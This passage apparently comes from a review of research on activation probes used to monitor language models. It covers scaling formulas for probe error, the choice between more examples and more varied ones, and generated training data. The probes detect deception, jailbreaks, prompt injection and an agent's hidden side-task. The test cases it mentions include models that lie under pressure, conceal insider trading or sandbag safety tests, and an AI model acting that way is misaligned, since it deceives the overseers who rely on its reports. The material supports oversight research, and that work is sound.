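The error floor also depends on which layer the probe reads. In tests with 100,000 labels, the best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the model. Using it instead of the last layer lowered the last-token probe's error by 0.018 on the 72B model and by more than 0.08 on the two smallest models. Changing layers requires no new data, and it lowered error by more than the formula predicts for going from 100,000 labels to a million.

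### Differences between model families

The same two formulas describe the other families, with different constants. The table gives the results for the all-layer probe on the truth task. The last two columns use the fitted formulas to compare the families at 8 billion parameters.

| Family | Developer | Doubling model size multiplies error by | Floor at 8B | Half-gain size at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
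| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 0.76 | 0.057 | 140 |
| Gemma-4 | Google | 0.79 | 0.072 | 440 |
| Ministral-3 | Mistral AI | 0.93 | 0.086 | 510 |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | 0.86 | 0.094 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-3 | Allen Institute for AI | 0.89 | 0.106 | 1,000 |

Alibaba's newer model family has a much lower floor than its older one and needs about an eighth as many labels to get halfway to its floor. So a developer who knows only a model's size and the task can't use another family's constants to decide how many labels to collect.

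The effect of doubling is uncertain for model families with few sizes. OLMo-3 has only two base models, and a line fits any two points exactly. When Wu and Wei fitted lines to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, compared with 0.22 when they fitted all seven together. The estimates became stable only with about four models spanning a tenfold range of sizes.

### Differences between tasks

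The label formula fits some of the six Qwen2.5 tasks poorly, so for all six, the measured numbers of labels are more informative than the fitted half-gain sizes. All results are for the all-layer probe, and the floors come from the size formula.

| Task | Doubling model size multiplies error by | Floor on 7B | Labels to reach 0.15 on 7B | Labels to reach 0.15 on 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.75 | 0.023 | 330 | 36 |
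| Sycophancy | 0.75 | 0.050 | 1,400 | 440 |
| Prompt injection | 0.88 | 0.063 | 1,600 | 79 |
| Policy violation | 0.89 | 0.093 | 11,000 | 2,800 |
| Truth | 0.86 | 0.095 | 16,000 | 790 |
| Jailbreak | 0.87 | 0.113 | 61,000 | 1,400 |

The general harm and jailbreak tasks apply the same criterion to largely the same requests, but the jailbreak requests are encoded or have jailbreak text added. This change raises the number of labels needed from 330 to 61,000 on the 7B model. On the 72B model, the number rises fortyfold, but only to 1,400. An estimate based on plainly worded requests would be far too low for a monitor that has to work on disguised ones.

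Performance on policy violation depends least on model size. The task's labels come from a mixture of human votes, lists of categories and judgements by language models, and Wu and Wei suspect that they contain more errors than the labels of the other tasks. Some errors in the test labels would limit the measured performance of any model, however large. The power law has no such limit, since E(N) keeps falling towards zero as N grows, so it can't hold for models of every size.

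### The last-token probe needs fewer labels

The last-token probe improves more gradually than the all-layer probe. To describe its curve, Wu and Wei add a steepness constant g:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g)

When g = 1, this is the earlier formula. For the last-token probe on Qwen2.5 and the truth task, g is 0.61 and the half-gain size, B, is 304, less than a tenth of the all-layer probe's. A lower g means the rest of the improvement takes more data relative to B. A probe with g = 1 has made 90% of its improvement at nine times B, while one with g = 0.61 needs about 37 times B.

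The two-cluster calculation offers a partial explanation. When the number of examples, n, is very small, it predicts that AUROC rises above 0.5 in proportion to √n (g = 0.5). When n is large, it predicts that the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n (g = 1). A single value fitted to the whole curve could well fall between the two.

On the truth task, the last-token probe beat the all-layer probe at every Qwen2.5 size when labels were scarce. With 32 labels on the 72B model, its AUROC was 0.28 higher. On the 32B model, the all-layer probe overtook it at about 9,100 labels, close to the 9,300 Wu and Wei had predicted from the smaller models. With a million labels, the two probes were almost equal on the 32B and 72B models, but on the 0.5B model the all-layer probe's AUROC was 0.08 higher.

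The all-layer probe has many more weights to set, and it also has to learn from tokens that carry no useful information. Wu and Wei isolated the second difficulty in a smaller experiment, which compared a probe that reads only the last token with an attention probe over the last 64 tokens, both using a single layer. With 100 labels, the last-token probe worked better on all three models. The attention probe worked better from 316 labels on the 32B model, 1,000 on the 7B model and 3,162 on the 1.5B model.

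These results suggest starting with a last-token probe and switching at about 10,000 labels. Wu and Wei tested that rule on 200 random combinations of model, task and number of labels. In 68% of them, it picked the better probe or one that scored within 0.005 of it. Formulas fitted to smaller models did so in 82%.

### Predicting results for a larger model

The formulas would be most useful if they let a developer predict the error on a new model before training any probes on it. Wu and Wei fitted them to at least the three smallest models in a family and predicted the error on the next larger model. With the largest number of labels, 72% of the 72 predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error. Over whole learning curves, only 47% of the 702 predictions were that close.

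Errors are often similar at neighbouring model sizes, so a developer could predict the error fairly well by assuming no change. At the largest number of labels, the size formula was typically off by 19% of the measured error, compared with 26% for assuming no change. The formula's advantage was clearer over bigger jumps in size. When fitted to the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models, it predicted the error for the 32B and 72B models to within 0.02 in 68% of 22 cases, compared with 23% for assuming no change from the 3B model.

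Wu and Wei also used the formulas to choose between collecting more labels and moving to a larger model. In one example, a developer has 10,000 labels for the truth task, has trained probes on Qwen2.5 models up to 7B, and wants an error of 0.13. The formulas predict that the 7B model would need 14,900 labels and the 14B model 7,230. Wu and Wei compare the two options by multiplying parameters by labels, which is proportional to the compute needed to run the training examples through the model. With parameters in billions, the product is about 113,000 for the 7B model and 107,000 for the 14B model, so the larger model needs slightly less compute. The measured learning curves agreed with this prediction.

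They repeated this for 45 choices and picked the cheaper option in 33, or 73%. A simpler rule, which moves to a larger model once the current curve flattens, was right in 26. The 45 choices were limited to cases where both options reached the target and one cost at least twice as much as the other. This excludes close calls, but also cases where the smaller model's floor keeps it from reaching the target.

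The definition of cost matters more than the success rate. In the example, the larger model saves about 6% of the compute but half of the labels. If experts have to write those labels, saving them could be worth far more than saving the compute. But a larger model costs more to run for every user, and a developer who has to monitor a particular model can't switch to another.

### Where the formulas fit badly

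Wu and Wei chose the label formula from six candidates after seeing the data. On the truth task with Qwen2.5, its typical miss was 0.017 when each model had its own half-gain size, against 0.028 for the next best formula with one constant per model. Among the formulas with one constant per model, it also fit best in nine of the ten combinations of task and model family they tried. It therefore summarizes these curves well, but may not fit others. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reviewed the evidence from across machine learning and found no formula that fits in every case. A good fit is also weak evidence about the cause, since quite different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape, as *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) shows for power laws.

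With a single B for all sizes, the typical miss on the truth task was 0.030 and the largest was 0.115. The square root is also an approximation. When Wu and Wei let the exponent of N vary, the best value for the all-layer probe ranged from 0.11 to 0.64, depending on the family and task.

On general harm and prompt injection, the formula's misses follow a pattern that could lead a developer to stop collecting data much too early. For prompt injection on the 32B model, the formula gives a half-gain size of about 20 labels and an error of 0.05 by 2,400 labels. The measured error at 2,400 labels was 0.10, and it didn't reach 0.05 until about 530,000 labels. Fitting g on these two tasks as well, instead of fixing it at 1, reduces the typical miss from over 0.04 to about 0.015.

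For assistants, the models that most need monitoring, the formulas err in the other direction. Wu and Wei trained last-token probes for truth on the assistant versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models. Formulas fitted to the base models overestimated the error at every model size and number of labels, by 0.084 on average. Refitting the formulas to the assistants lowered B from 281 to 16, which would put the half-gain size on the 7B model at about six labels, fewer than in any training set they used. The formulas still work for assistants if a developer fits them to assistants.

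A probe can have a high AUROC but poor recall at a strict threshold, so Wu and Wei also fitted the formulas to the share of positive examples missed at a 1% false-positive rate. On the tasks they checked, the formulas were typically off by 0.02 to 0.06, somewhat more than for probe error. The general form of the curves therefore doesn't depend on using AUROC.

All these curves come from probes trained and tested on examples from the same datasets. For the three harm tasks, the test requests are new, but Claude wrote them under the same instructions as the training requests, and in two of the tasks they appear inside wrappers from the same collections. Real users would write differently, and learning curves measured on other kinds of text can look quite different.

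The truth and sycophancy tests are somewhat harder because Wu and Wei split these datasets by relation. A probe might be trained on statements about birthplaces and political parties, then tested on statements about marriages. Its training labels cover fewer than 37 relations, however many labels there are. Part of the floor for truth may therefore come from too few kinds of statement, and adding relations might lower the floor without a larger model.

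## More examples or more kinds of examples

A deployed probe will process texts unlike those in its training set. To prepare, a developer can collect more examples of the kinds already in the set or add new kinds. Researchers have usually recommended adding new kinds. Two studies from October 2026 suggest that the better choice depends on the concept, how many examples the developer already has, and whether the new kinds are those the probe will process in use.

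### The case for variety

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe classified 82% of new TruthfulQA answers correctly but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

Liu and colleagues then trained a probe on 41 datasets from 14 types of task. They tested it on three types of task missing from the training data: answering questions from memory, summarizing, and completing sentences. Accuracy on these rose to 69%. It generally kept rising as they added types of task, but ten examples from each dataset (410 in total) worked about as well as 800 from each (up to 32,800 in total). The figure of 410 somewhat understates how much labelled data they used, because they chose which parts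 of the model the probe should read using 100 further labelled examples from each dataset.

Their results also show that training on the same kind of text as the test can help a lot. On XSum, a collection of news summaries, accuracy was 64% with no summaries in the training data. Adding a different summary dataset raised it to 66%, and adding examples from XSum raised it to 90%. Some of the last increase may have come from the probe learning to recognise a language model's writing style, because a model wrote the false summaries while the true ones came with the dataset.

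Kramár and colleagues also recommend varied training data, based on their cyberattack probes for Gemini, but conclude that a probe also needs a suitable design to work on many kinds of text. Their training data included single-message attacks, attacks spread over several turns, ordinary harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that resemble attacks. They kept long prompts, known jailbreaks and attacks from automated red-teaming for testing only. Their new designs worked on long prompts, but jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained difficult, even though the training data included multi-turn attacks.

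### Three concepts, from 10 to 590 examples

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Ankush Checkervarty asked whether variety in the examples helps as much for one concept as for another. The study compares three concepts on 14 test sets, which contain 6,462 conversations in total. Each test set represents one kind of example.

| Concept | Kinds |
|---|---|
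| The situation is high-stakes | Chatbot conversations; clinical documents; doctor–patient dialogues; tool calls by an AI agent |
| The reply is harmful to a person | Decisions by an AI in an institutional role; everyday requests; requests that call for a refusal; personal dilemmas |
| The reply follows the instruction | Needless refusals; answers based on stereotypes; contradictions of a supplied text; exaggerations; answers from an outdated document; repeated answers to an earlier question |

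The six kinds for the instruction concept are different ways of failing to do what the user asked, each paired with a reply that does what the user asked. Four language models wrote the training conversations, using either a definition of the concept alone or the definition and a description of the kinds. Checkervarty trained linear probes on activations from Google's Gemma-3-27B, using random samples of 10 to 590 of these conversations.

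With the more detailed descriptions, reducing the training set from 590 to 80 examples lowered AUROC by at most 0.02 for high-stakes situations and 0.06 for harmful replies. For instructions, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.21, depending on which model wrote the examples. This larger drop is not simply because instructions are harder to detect, since probes trained directly on conversations from the test sets reached an AUROC of about 0.98 for all three concepts.

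Checkervarty compared the curves by fitting each with a formula of the same form as the one Wu and Wei used for last-token probes. The median half-gain size, the number of training examples at which a probe has made half of its improvement, was 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instructions.

The choice of test set explained 42–45% of the variation in the logarithm of the half-gain size, mostly because of differences between concepts. The model that wrote the examples, the amount of detail in its prompt and the probed model together explained less than 10%. Wu and Wei found a much larger effect of the probed model, but they compared models of very different sizes within one family, while Checkervarty used four models from different families. Many of Checkervarty's individual half-gain sizes are rough estimates. For a third of the curves that rose at all, the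 95% interval for the half-gain size spans more than a factor of ten, so the medians are more reliable than any single value.

These numbers also leave out the real labelled conversations that Checkervarty checked each probe on to decide when to stop training it. There were between 290 and 1,908 of these per concept, from the same sources as the test sets. A developer with only 80 generated examples would not have them.

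### How well one kind covers the others

The instruction concept has six kinds of examples and the others have four, but this difference is too small to explain a sevenfold gap in half-gain size. Checkervarty traced most of the gap to coverage, meaning how well examples of one kind teach a probe to recognise the others.

Take replies that repeat the answer to an earlier question. The coverage test compares three learning curves on the test set for that kind: one for training on that kind alone, one for training on a mixture of all six, and one for training on the mixture without that kind. It yields three statistics:

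- R is the half-gain size for the mixture divided by the half-gain size for the kind alone. If every kind teaches the probe equally well, R is 1. If the other kinds teach it nothing, only one in K examples in the mixture is useful, where K is the number of kinds, and R is K.
- G is the gain in AUROC from the mixture without that kind, as a share of the gain from the whole mixture.
- T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the other kinds in the same collection. A developer can measure it without a separate test set or a learning curve.

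The table gives medians, first for generated conversations and then for real ones. The last column gives an estimate of R, using a rule explained below.

| Concept | Source | Half-gain size, one kind | Half-gain size, mixture | R | G | T | R from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| Instruction | Real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 5.1 |
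| Harmful | Generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.8 |
| Harmful | Real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| High-stakes | Generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.1 |
| High-stakes | Real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.8 |

When a probe learns from a single kind of example, the three concepts need similar numbers of generated examples, between 7 and 11. When it learns from a mixture of kinds, the half-gain size for instructions is about ten times that of the other two concepts, compared with 1.6 times within a single kind. On a logarithmic scale, coverage accounts for 79% of the gap on generated conversations and 66% on real ones.

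How well a probe works on new kinds of examples may depend on how much they have in common with its training examples. A probe trained on real examples of needless refusals performed close to chance on the other five ways of failing to follow an instruction. Recognising "I can't help with that" is little help in finding a reply that contradicts a document. High-stakes situations seem to have more in common, whether they involve a patient's records or a tool call that issues a tornado warning.

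The angles between probes barely show this difference. Checkervarty computed a difference-of-means direction for each kind of example. The directions for different kinds were about as close to perpendicular for high-stakes situations as for instructions, but a direction computed from one kind separated the examples of another much better for high-stakes situations (AUROC 0.95, against 0.82 for instructions). The two-cluster calculation shows how this can happen. With 320 examples in 4,096 dimensions, a probe's direction is 61° from the true one but still has an AUROC of 0.916. Two such probes with independent errors would be about 76° apart, even though both detect the same thing. A wide angle between two probes is therefore weak evidence that they have learned different concepts.

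### Estimating the number of examples from T

Checkervarty offers a rule for estimating R from T:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

The formula R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T) is linear in T. If T is 1, each kind fully covers the others and R is 1. If T is 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing, R is K. For generated instruction examples, K = 6 and T = 0.80, so the formula gives R = 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3, while the measured value was 5.3. For high-stakes situations, K = 4 and T = 0.98, so it gives R = 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.02 = 1.12, while the measured value was 1.2.

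The rule correctly predicts which concept needs more examples, but it underestimates how many an instruction probe needs. Multiplying the 11 examples for a single kind by 3 gives a half-gain size of 33 for the mixture, while the measured median was 117. Getting more than half the gain would take still more examples.

For individual test sets, the rule came within a factor of two of the measured R on 12 of 14 with real conversations and 8 of 13 with generated ones. This is only slightly better than guessing 2.5 for every test set, which would have been that close on 11 and 7, although nobody could have known beforehand that 2.5 was a good guess. Within one concept, T also did not predict which kinds would need the most examples. T is mainly useful for comparing concepts before spending money on data.

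The rule also assumes that adding examples of other kinds can't make the probe worse. On generated conversations in which the assistant repeats an earlier answer, R was 32, far above the supposed maximum of six. Some of the excess is probably noise, since a single estimate of R can be off by a factor of ten. But examples of unrelated kinds could also make the probe worse if they lead it to rely on features that don't matter for the kind in question.

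### 28 families of falsehoods

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used far more data in *Telling FIBS*. Their dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families that differ in topic or format. Each label records whether the assistant's final message contains a claim that the assistant should recognise as false, usually because the transcript contradicts it.

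Most of the transcripts, in 19 families, start from an existing dataset. In one of these, a public relations assistant might answer a journalist either truthfully or falsely. A follow-up question then asks, for example, "Did you respond truthfully just now?" The reply "Yes, I was being straight with you" is true after an honest answer and false after a lie, while the reverse holds for an admission of error. To predict the label, a probe therefore has to use the relation between the final reply and the honesty of the earlier answer, because neither is enough alone.

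Five more families come from settings in which language models lie under pressure or without being directly told to. These settings include the games Among Us and Werewolf, price negotiations, and conversations in which a user insists that a correct answer is wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues added off-policy replies to these families so that a probe could not treat on-policy text as a sign of lying. The remaining four families cover cases such as misreported tool results and very long documents.

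Each family has at most 8,000 transcripts, and exactly half of all transcripts in the dataset contain a falsehood. The researchers also controlled for transcript length and the number of messages. They generated 455,899 candidates and kept only those whose labels four inexpensive language models all agreed with. They estimate that this filtering lowered the share of wrong labels from around 6% to below 2%. Claude Fable 5 then checked random samples from every family, which gave an overall error rate of 0.74%.

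This rate measures disagreement with Claude Fable 5. For 13 of the families, the four filtering models also used a rubric revised to settle ambiguous cases the way Claude Fable 5 had. The low rate therefore shows that the labels are consistent, but not necessarily that people would agree with them. Requiring four judges to agree probably also removed many borderline falsehoods, leaving mostly clear ones.

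### More rows with the same families

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on transcripts of AI agents from SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office tasks. In half the transcripts, the agent also pursued a hidden task that the user had not asked for, and the probe had to detect the steps from the start of that task onward. None of the 28 families contains such transcripts.

They trained four types of probe on 3,000 to 152,980 rows. The sets of up to 39,000 rows drew equally from each family, while the largest set used every training row, so its families differed in size. Larger sets therefore added examples but no new families. LinearEnsemble averages separate linear probes on six layers, and MLPEnsemble does the same with small neural networks. EFC uses the averages of activations and how they vary together, across many tokens and all six layers. The axial probe is a small transformer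 that also reads all six layers. On Qwen3.5-397B, the probes range from about 25,000 weights for LinearEnsemble to 7.3 million for the axial probe.

The table shows how much AUROC rose between 39,000 rows and the full set. An asterisk marks gains whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Probe | Qwen3.5-397B | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | 0.003 | 0.007* | 0.004* |
| MLPEnsemble | 0.006 | 0.175 | 0.005 |
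| EFC | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.0005* |
| Axial | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.004 |

All 12 changes are gains, and Hollinsworth and colleagues see no clear sign that the probes have stopped improving. The largest gain is somewhat suspect because it compares the full set with a single random sample of 39,000 rows. The researchers also chose the training settings on Qwen3.5-397B, and those settings suited this combination of probe and model badly.

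### More families with the same number of rows

A separate experiment on Qwen3.5-397B varied the number of families while keeping the number of rows fixed. For example, a probe's 6,000 training rows could all come from one family, or about 214 could come from each of the 28. The experiment used 640 probes in all, with every combination repeated for ten random orderings of the families.

Of 108 comparisons between a smaller and a larger number of families, only 16 showed a clear gain from more families, and one showed a small loss. Chance alone would produce about three apparent gains. Nearly all the clear gains came with 6,000 rows, and most were over training on a single family. The number of families changed average AUROC by at most 0.015 at 15,000 rows and 0.005 at 39,000 rows. The results at 3,000 rows varied too much between orderings to show whether the number of families had an effect.

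Variety may still matter. At 6,000 rows, training on several families instead of one raised AUROC by up to 0.049, while quadrupling the rows from 39,000 on the same model raised it by at most 0.010. Because no family has more than about 7,500 training rows, nobody could test whether 39,000 examples of a single family would do as well as a mixture. Every training set of that size had at least 14 families, so all of them were already varied.

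### Reconciling the results

The studies use different standards for when a probe has stopped improving. Checkervarty counts a curve as flat once no further doubling of the data adds more than 0.01 to AUROC. Going from 39,000 to 152,980 rows is about two doublings, and ten of the 12 gains in the table average less than 0.01 per doubling, so most of those curves were already flat by this standard. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead plot probe error on a logarithmic scale, on which Wu and Wei's results showed steady progress.

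The logarithmic scale is more informative when a probe is already good. The axial probe reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on Kimi K3 when trained on all the data, so a gain of 0.026 would have removed more than half of the error remaining at 39,000 rows. LinearEnsemble reached 0.89 on the same model, so its gain of 0.007 would have removed only about 6%.

The two studies also cover different parts of the learning curve. Checkervarty stopped at 590 examples, while the smallest FIBS training set has 3,000, or 107 per family. Suppose training a probe on one of the 28 families didn't help it with any other, so R was 28. Even with the largest single-kind median, 17 examples, the mixture's half-gain size would be 28 × 17 = 476 rows. Larger probes may well need more, but coverage in Checkervarty's sense was probably almost complete long before 39,000 rows. The later gains must then come from something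 finer than having seen each family.

Variety within the families is a plausible source. One family of persona conversations draws on more than 3,500 scenarios. Its follow-up questions come in 13 categories, from direct questions about honesty to requests for sources, and about half are specific to the conversation. A larger sample from such a family adds new situations as well as more examples of old ones. Each of Checkervarty's kinds covers a narrower situation, such as a harmless question that the assistant either answers or declines. By that standard, the 28 families might count as hundreds of kinds.

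The families also overlap, because the 19 that start from existing datasets all use the same procedure to add follow-up questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a similar format in the test. To score an agent's step, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and the answer "No." A probe trained on just one of those 19 families has therefore already learned from the test's format, so further families add less than you would expect from their number.

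Perhaps the most important difference is whether the training data included the kind of data on which the probe was tested. Every one of Checkervarty's test sets had a matching kind in the detailed training data, so adding kinds to a narrow training set would eventually add the right one. Adding families from FIBS never added transcripts of office agents with hidden tasks. The XSum results of Liu and colleagues fit this explanation because another summary dataset helped much less than XSum itself. However, Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy on unfamiliar tasks rose with the number of training tasks, so unrelated kinds can also help, at least when the training set starts out narrow.

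The concepts may also differ in how alike their examples look in the activations. High-stakes situations seem to look alike, but Hollinsworth and colleagues cite research suggesting that models represent different forms of deception differently. If most falsehoods do look alike, a few families would be enough to learn what they have in common. Measuring T between the families in the public FIBS dataset would help to settle whether they do.

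Probe size is a weaker explanation. On held-out FIBS transcripts from Qwen3.5-397B, the axial probe had an AUROC of 0.998, compared with an average of 0.925 for the linear probes, so a larger probe can learn more from the same varied data. That may be why the axial probe gained most from the last 114,000 rows on two of the three models, leaving aside the doubtful MLPEnsemble result. But extra families made little difference to any of the four probe types, including the linear ones, at 15,000 rows or more.

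These results suggest that a developer with a few hundred examples is better off listing the kinds of conversation the probe is likely to be used on and getting a few dozen examples of each. If T is low, each kind needs its own examples because the other kinds will not make up for a gap, but this matters less if T is high. A developer who has tens of thousands of examples from many kinds can expect only small gains in AUROC from collecting more of the same, though these may be worthwhile if false alarms are a serious problem.

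## Training probes on generated prompts

A language model can quickly write examples of every kind of conversation that a probe should recognise. McKenzie and colleagues needed about three hours to generate roughly 8,000 training examples with GPT-4o. Making the two classes differ in the concept and little else is harder. Some researchers have the generator write separate texts for each class. Others use the same text for both classes and change the instruction before it, but this causes other problems.

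### Generating conversations in steps

When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, it overused particular words to convey the stakes, so they split the generation into steps.

GPT-4o first described pairs of situations, one with high stakes and one with low stakes. Each request named a domain, a group of people and a reason why the stakes might be high. For example, one request named the environment, teachers and students, and permanent harm. GPT-4o's high-stakes situation was a class finding more and more dead fish on a beach because a chemical plant is dumping untreated waste, and its low-stakes situation was pupils losing interest in their school's composting project.

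GPT-4o then wrote a pair of messages for each pair of situations. Its instructions specified the same tone, language, length and style for both messages, which were to be as similar as the situations allowed. In one pair with a vulnerable tone, one message is a plea for a way to gather evidence against the chemical plant, and the other is from an anxious teacher who wants to revive enthusiasm for compost. The messages in the full dataset cover four languages and four tones, and range from about 20 to 200 words.

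GPT-4o then rated each message's stakes from 1 to 10, and its own confidence in that rating on the same scale. McKenzie and colleagues dropped messages with stakes between 4 and 7 or confidence below 8, including one that argued for disclosing an error but gave no hint of what the error was. Finally, they trained a bag-of-words classifier and removed the messages dominated by the words it relied on most.

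These pairs are much less closely matched than the minimal pairs of Wu and Wei, since dead fish and compost differ in many ways besides their stakes. Individual words were also informative enough for a bag-of-words classifier to get 88.9% of the training data right, with "crisis" and "safety" associated with high stakes and "delightful" and "whiskers" with low. The probe did learn more than vocabulary, because a classifier trained on word statistics did much worse on real conversations. But single words still caused some of its errors. It scored a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency".

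### Results on real conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on six existing collections: harmful requests to a chatbot, medical reports, doctor–patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, attempts to provoke harmful answers, and tool calls by an AI agent. Only the tool calls were synthetic. The average length of an example ranged from 23 to 804 tokens across the collections, compared with 99 in the generated data.

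An attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on these outside collections, compared with more than 0.99 on new generated messages.

The probe performed about as well as medium-sized language models that read the whole conversation and judge its stakes, using about a millionth of the compute. The largest language models did better. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best of them caught 55% of high-stakes conversations, while the best probe caught 43%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to use alone where a false alarm affects a user. They suggest screening every conversation with a probe and sending the uncertain cases to a language model.

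Some of the probe's errors came from gaps in the generated data, which did not include tool use or psychological harm. For instance, the probe raised false alarms on very short social media posts such as "What's the schedule?" It also missed tool calls whose stakes depend on the setting, such as looking up a stock price that a company uses to make trades.

The best probe design depended on the amount of generated data. With small training sets, the probe that averages over all tokens did best. The attention probe and the softmax probe, which gives more weight to tokens with high scores, needed more examples to reach their best performance. The softmax probe has no more parameters to learn than the averaging probe, so the number of parameters can't be the only reason these probes needed more examples.

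McKenzie and colleagues took probes already trained on the generated messages and trained them further on real conversations, half of them high-stakes, from the same collections as the test data. As few as 32 conversations clearly improved AUROC, and with more, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. The generated data still helped, since probes trained only on real conversations did worse, even with 256 of them.

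Training on the generated data first also worked slightly better than mixing it with the real conversations, although the researchers included each real conversation five times in the mixture. At that rate, 32 real conversations would still make up only 2% of the mixture. The real conversations probably help partly because the probe learns how people write in that particular collection. This is useful to a developer who knows where the probe will run, but the gain may not carry over to another product.

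### Checking GPT-4o's labels

GPT-4o also labelled the test conversations. If its labels reflect an unusual standard for what counts as high-stakes, a probe that learned this standard would do better on the test. The comparison with prompted language models may also favour the probe somewhat, because those models were not trained on GPT-4o's labels. The researchers removed ambiguous conversations from the test sets, but a deployed probe would have to score them.

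To check GPT-4o's labels, McKenzie and colleagues rated about 20 conversations from each collection, with two raters per conversation. After they converted the ratings to "high" or "low", the raters agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time.

People agreed more with GPT-4o than with each other, which is what we would expect if GPT-4o's labels were accurate and people sometimes made mistakes. Suppose each person independently mislabels 13% of the conversations. Each would then agree with a perfect labeller 87% of the time. Two people would agree when both were right or both were wrong, which is 0.87² + 0.13², or about 77% of the time.

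However, the evidence is too weak to establish this. The 95% intervals extend 9 percentage points either way for agreement with GPT-4o and 14 for agreement between people. The raters were the researchers, and they rated only conversations that GPT-4o had found clear. Agreement was lowest on the attempts to provoke harmful answers, which often require cultural knowledge. People agreed with GPT-4o on 75% of these and with each other on 58%. The check makes it unlikely that the labels are badly wrong overall, but it can't show how the probe would do on borderline cases.

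### Contrasting instructions

A reader can judge from a conversation's text whether it is high-stakes, but examples of deception are harder to write because the same sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake. Some researchers therefore run the same text through a model after opposite instructions and train the probe to tell the two cases apart.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), adapting earlier work by Andy Zou and colleagues. As *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes it, one instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. After each instruction, the researchers insert the same statement as the model's reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on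 Earth." They discard the activations over the last five tokens, so the probe is trained on activations over "The blue whale is the", before the statement has become true or false. It has to learn which instruction preceded them.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on replies from Llama-3.3-70B in more realistic situations, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96. It caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies when they set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies unrelated to deception.

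This kind of threshold is practical because it needs no examples of deception, and most false alarms would occur in ordinary chat. But it doesn't control the false-positive rate on honest replies in situations that might lead a model to lie. The probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies. In follow-up work, Avi Parrack and colleagues found that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play as well.

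### Which instructions to contrast

Natarajan and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-9b, a much smaller model, and tested it on ten deception datasets. The mean AUROC was only 0.689. The probe reached 0.984 when the model had to convince someone of a falsehood. It did worse than guessing, at 0.374, on MASK questions where the model was under pressure to lie about well-known facts.

To find out what affects performance, they trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, layers, sets of facts and choices of tokens. The table shows how much of the variance in AUROC each factor explained, for Gemma and in a repeat on Llama-3.3-70B.

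| Factor | Gemma-2-9b | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens read by the probe | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Natarajan and colleagues summarize this as the instructions mattering far more than the training data, but the instructions are themselves part of the probe's training data, and the only part that differs between the two classes. The facts are the same in both, so switching their topic from whales to historical events changes the contrast little. Developers therefore have more reason to work on what separates the classes than to vary what they share. The exact percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They tried only three layers on Gemma, for example, so the 2.7% may understate how much a bad choice of layer could hurt performance.

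They next looked for better instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 34 pairs of instructions that phrase the general contrast between honesty and deception in different ways, and 16 that each target one type of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or white lies. In the pair about pressure to lie, the honest instruction is to state the truth even when it is inconvenient, and the dishonest one is to give the more convenient answer even if it is inaccurate. Seven control pairs covered harmless behaviour such as joking.

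The best single pair, chosen on a small validation set, raised mean AUROC by 0.032, to 0.721. Choosing the best targeted pair separately for each test dataset raised the mean by 0.108, to 0.797. AUROC improved most on the MASK questions about known facts, from 0.374 to 0.697. A pair about concealment raised AUROC on the deliberate underperformance task from 0.518 to 0.657.

The gain of 0.108 overstates what to expect on new data, because the researchers picked each winner using the same data they used to report its score. They therefore ran two further tests. In one, they chose the best pair on half of a dataset and checked it on the other half, where it came first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. In the other, they generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types of deception. The matching probe beat the original one on 12 of these datasets but ranked in the top three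 of the 16 on only eight, compared with three by chance. Knowing the type of deception in advance helps, but it isn't enough to reliably identify the best instructions.

Probes trained directly on part of each test dataset did much better using the same activations. Their AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, although some of this may come from shortcuts within a dataset. So the activations probably contained the needed information in most cases, but training on the generated contrast gave the probe the wrong direction.

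### Intent or instruction

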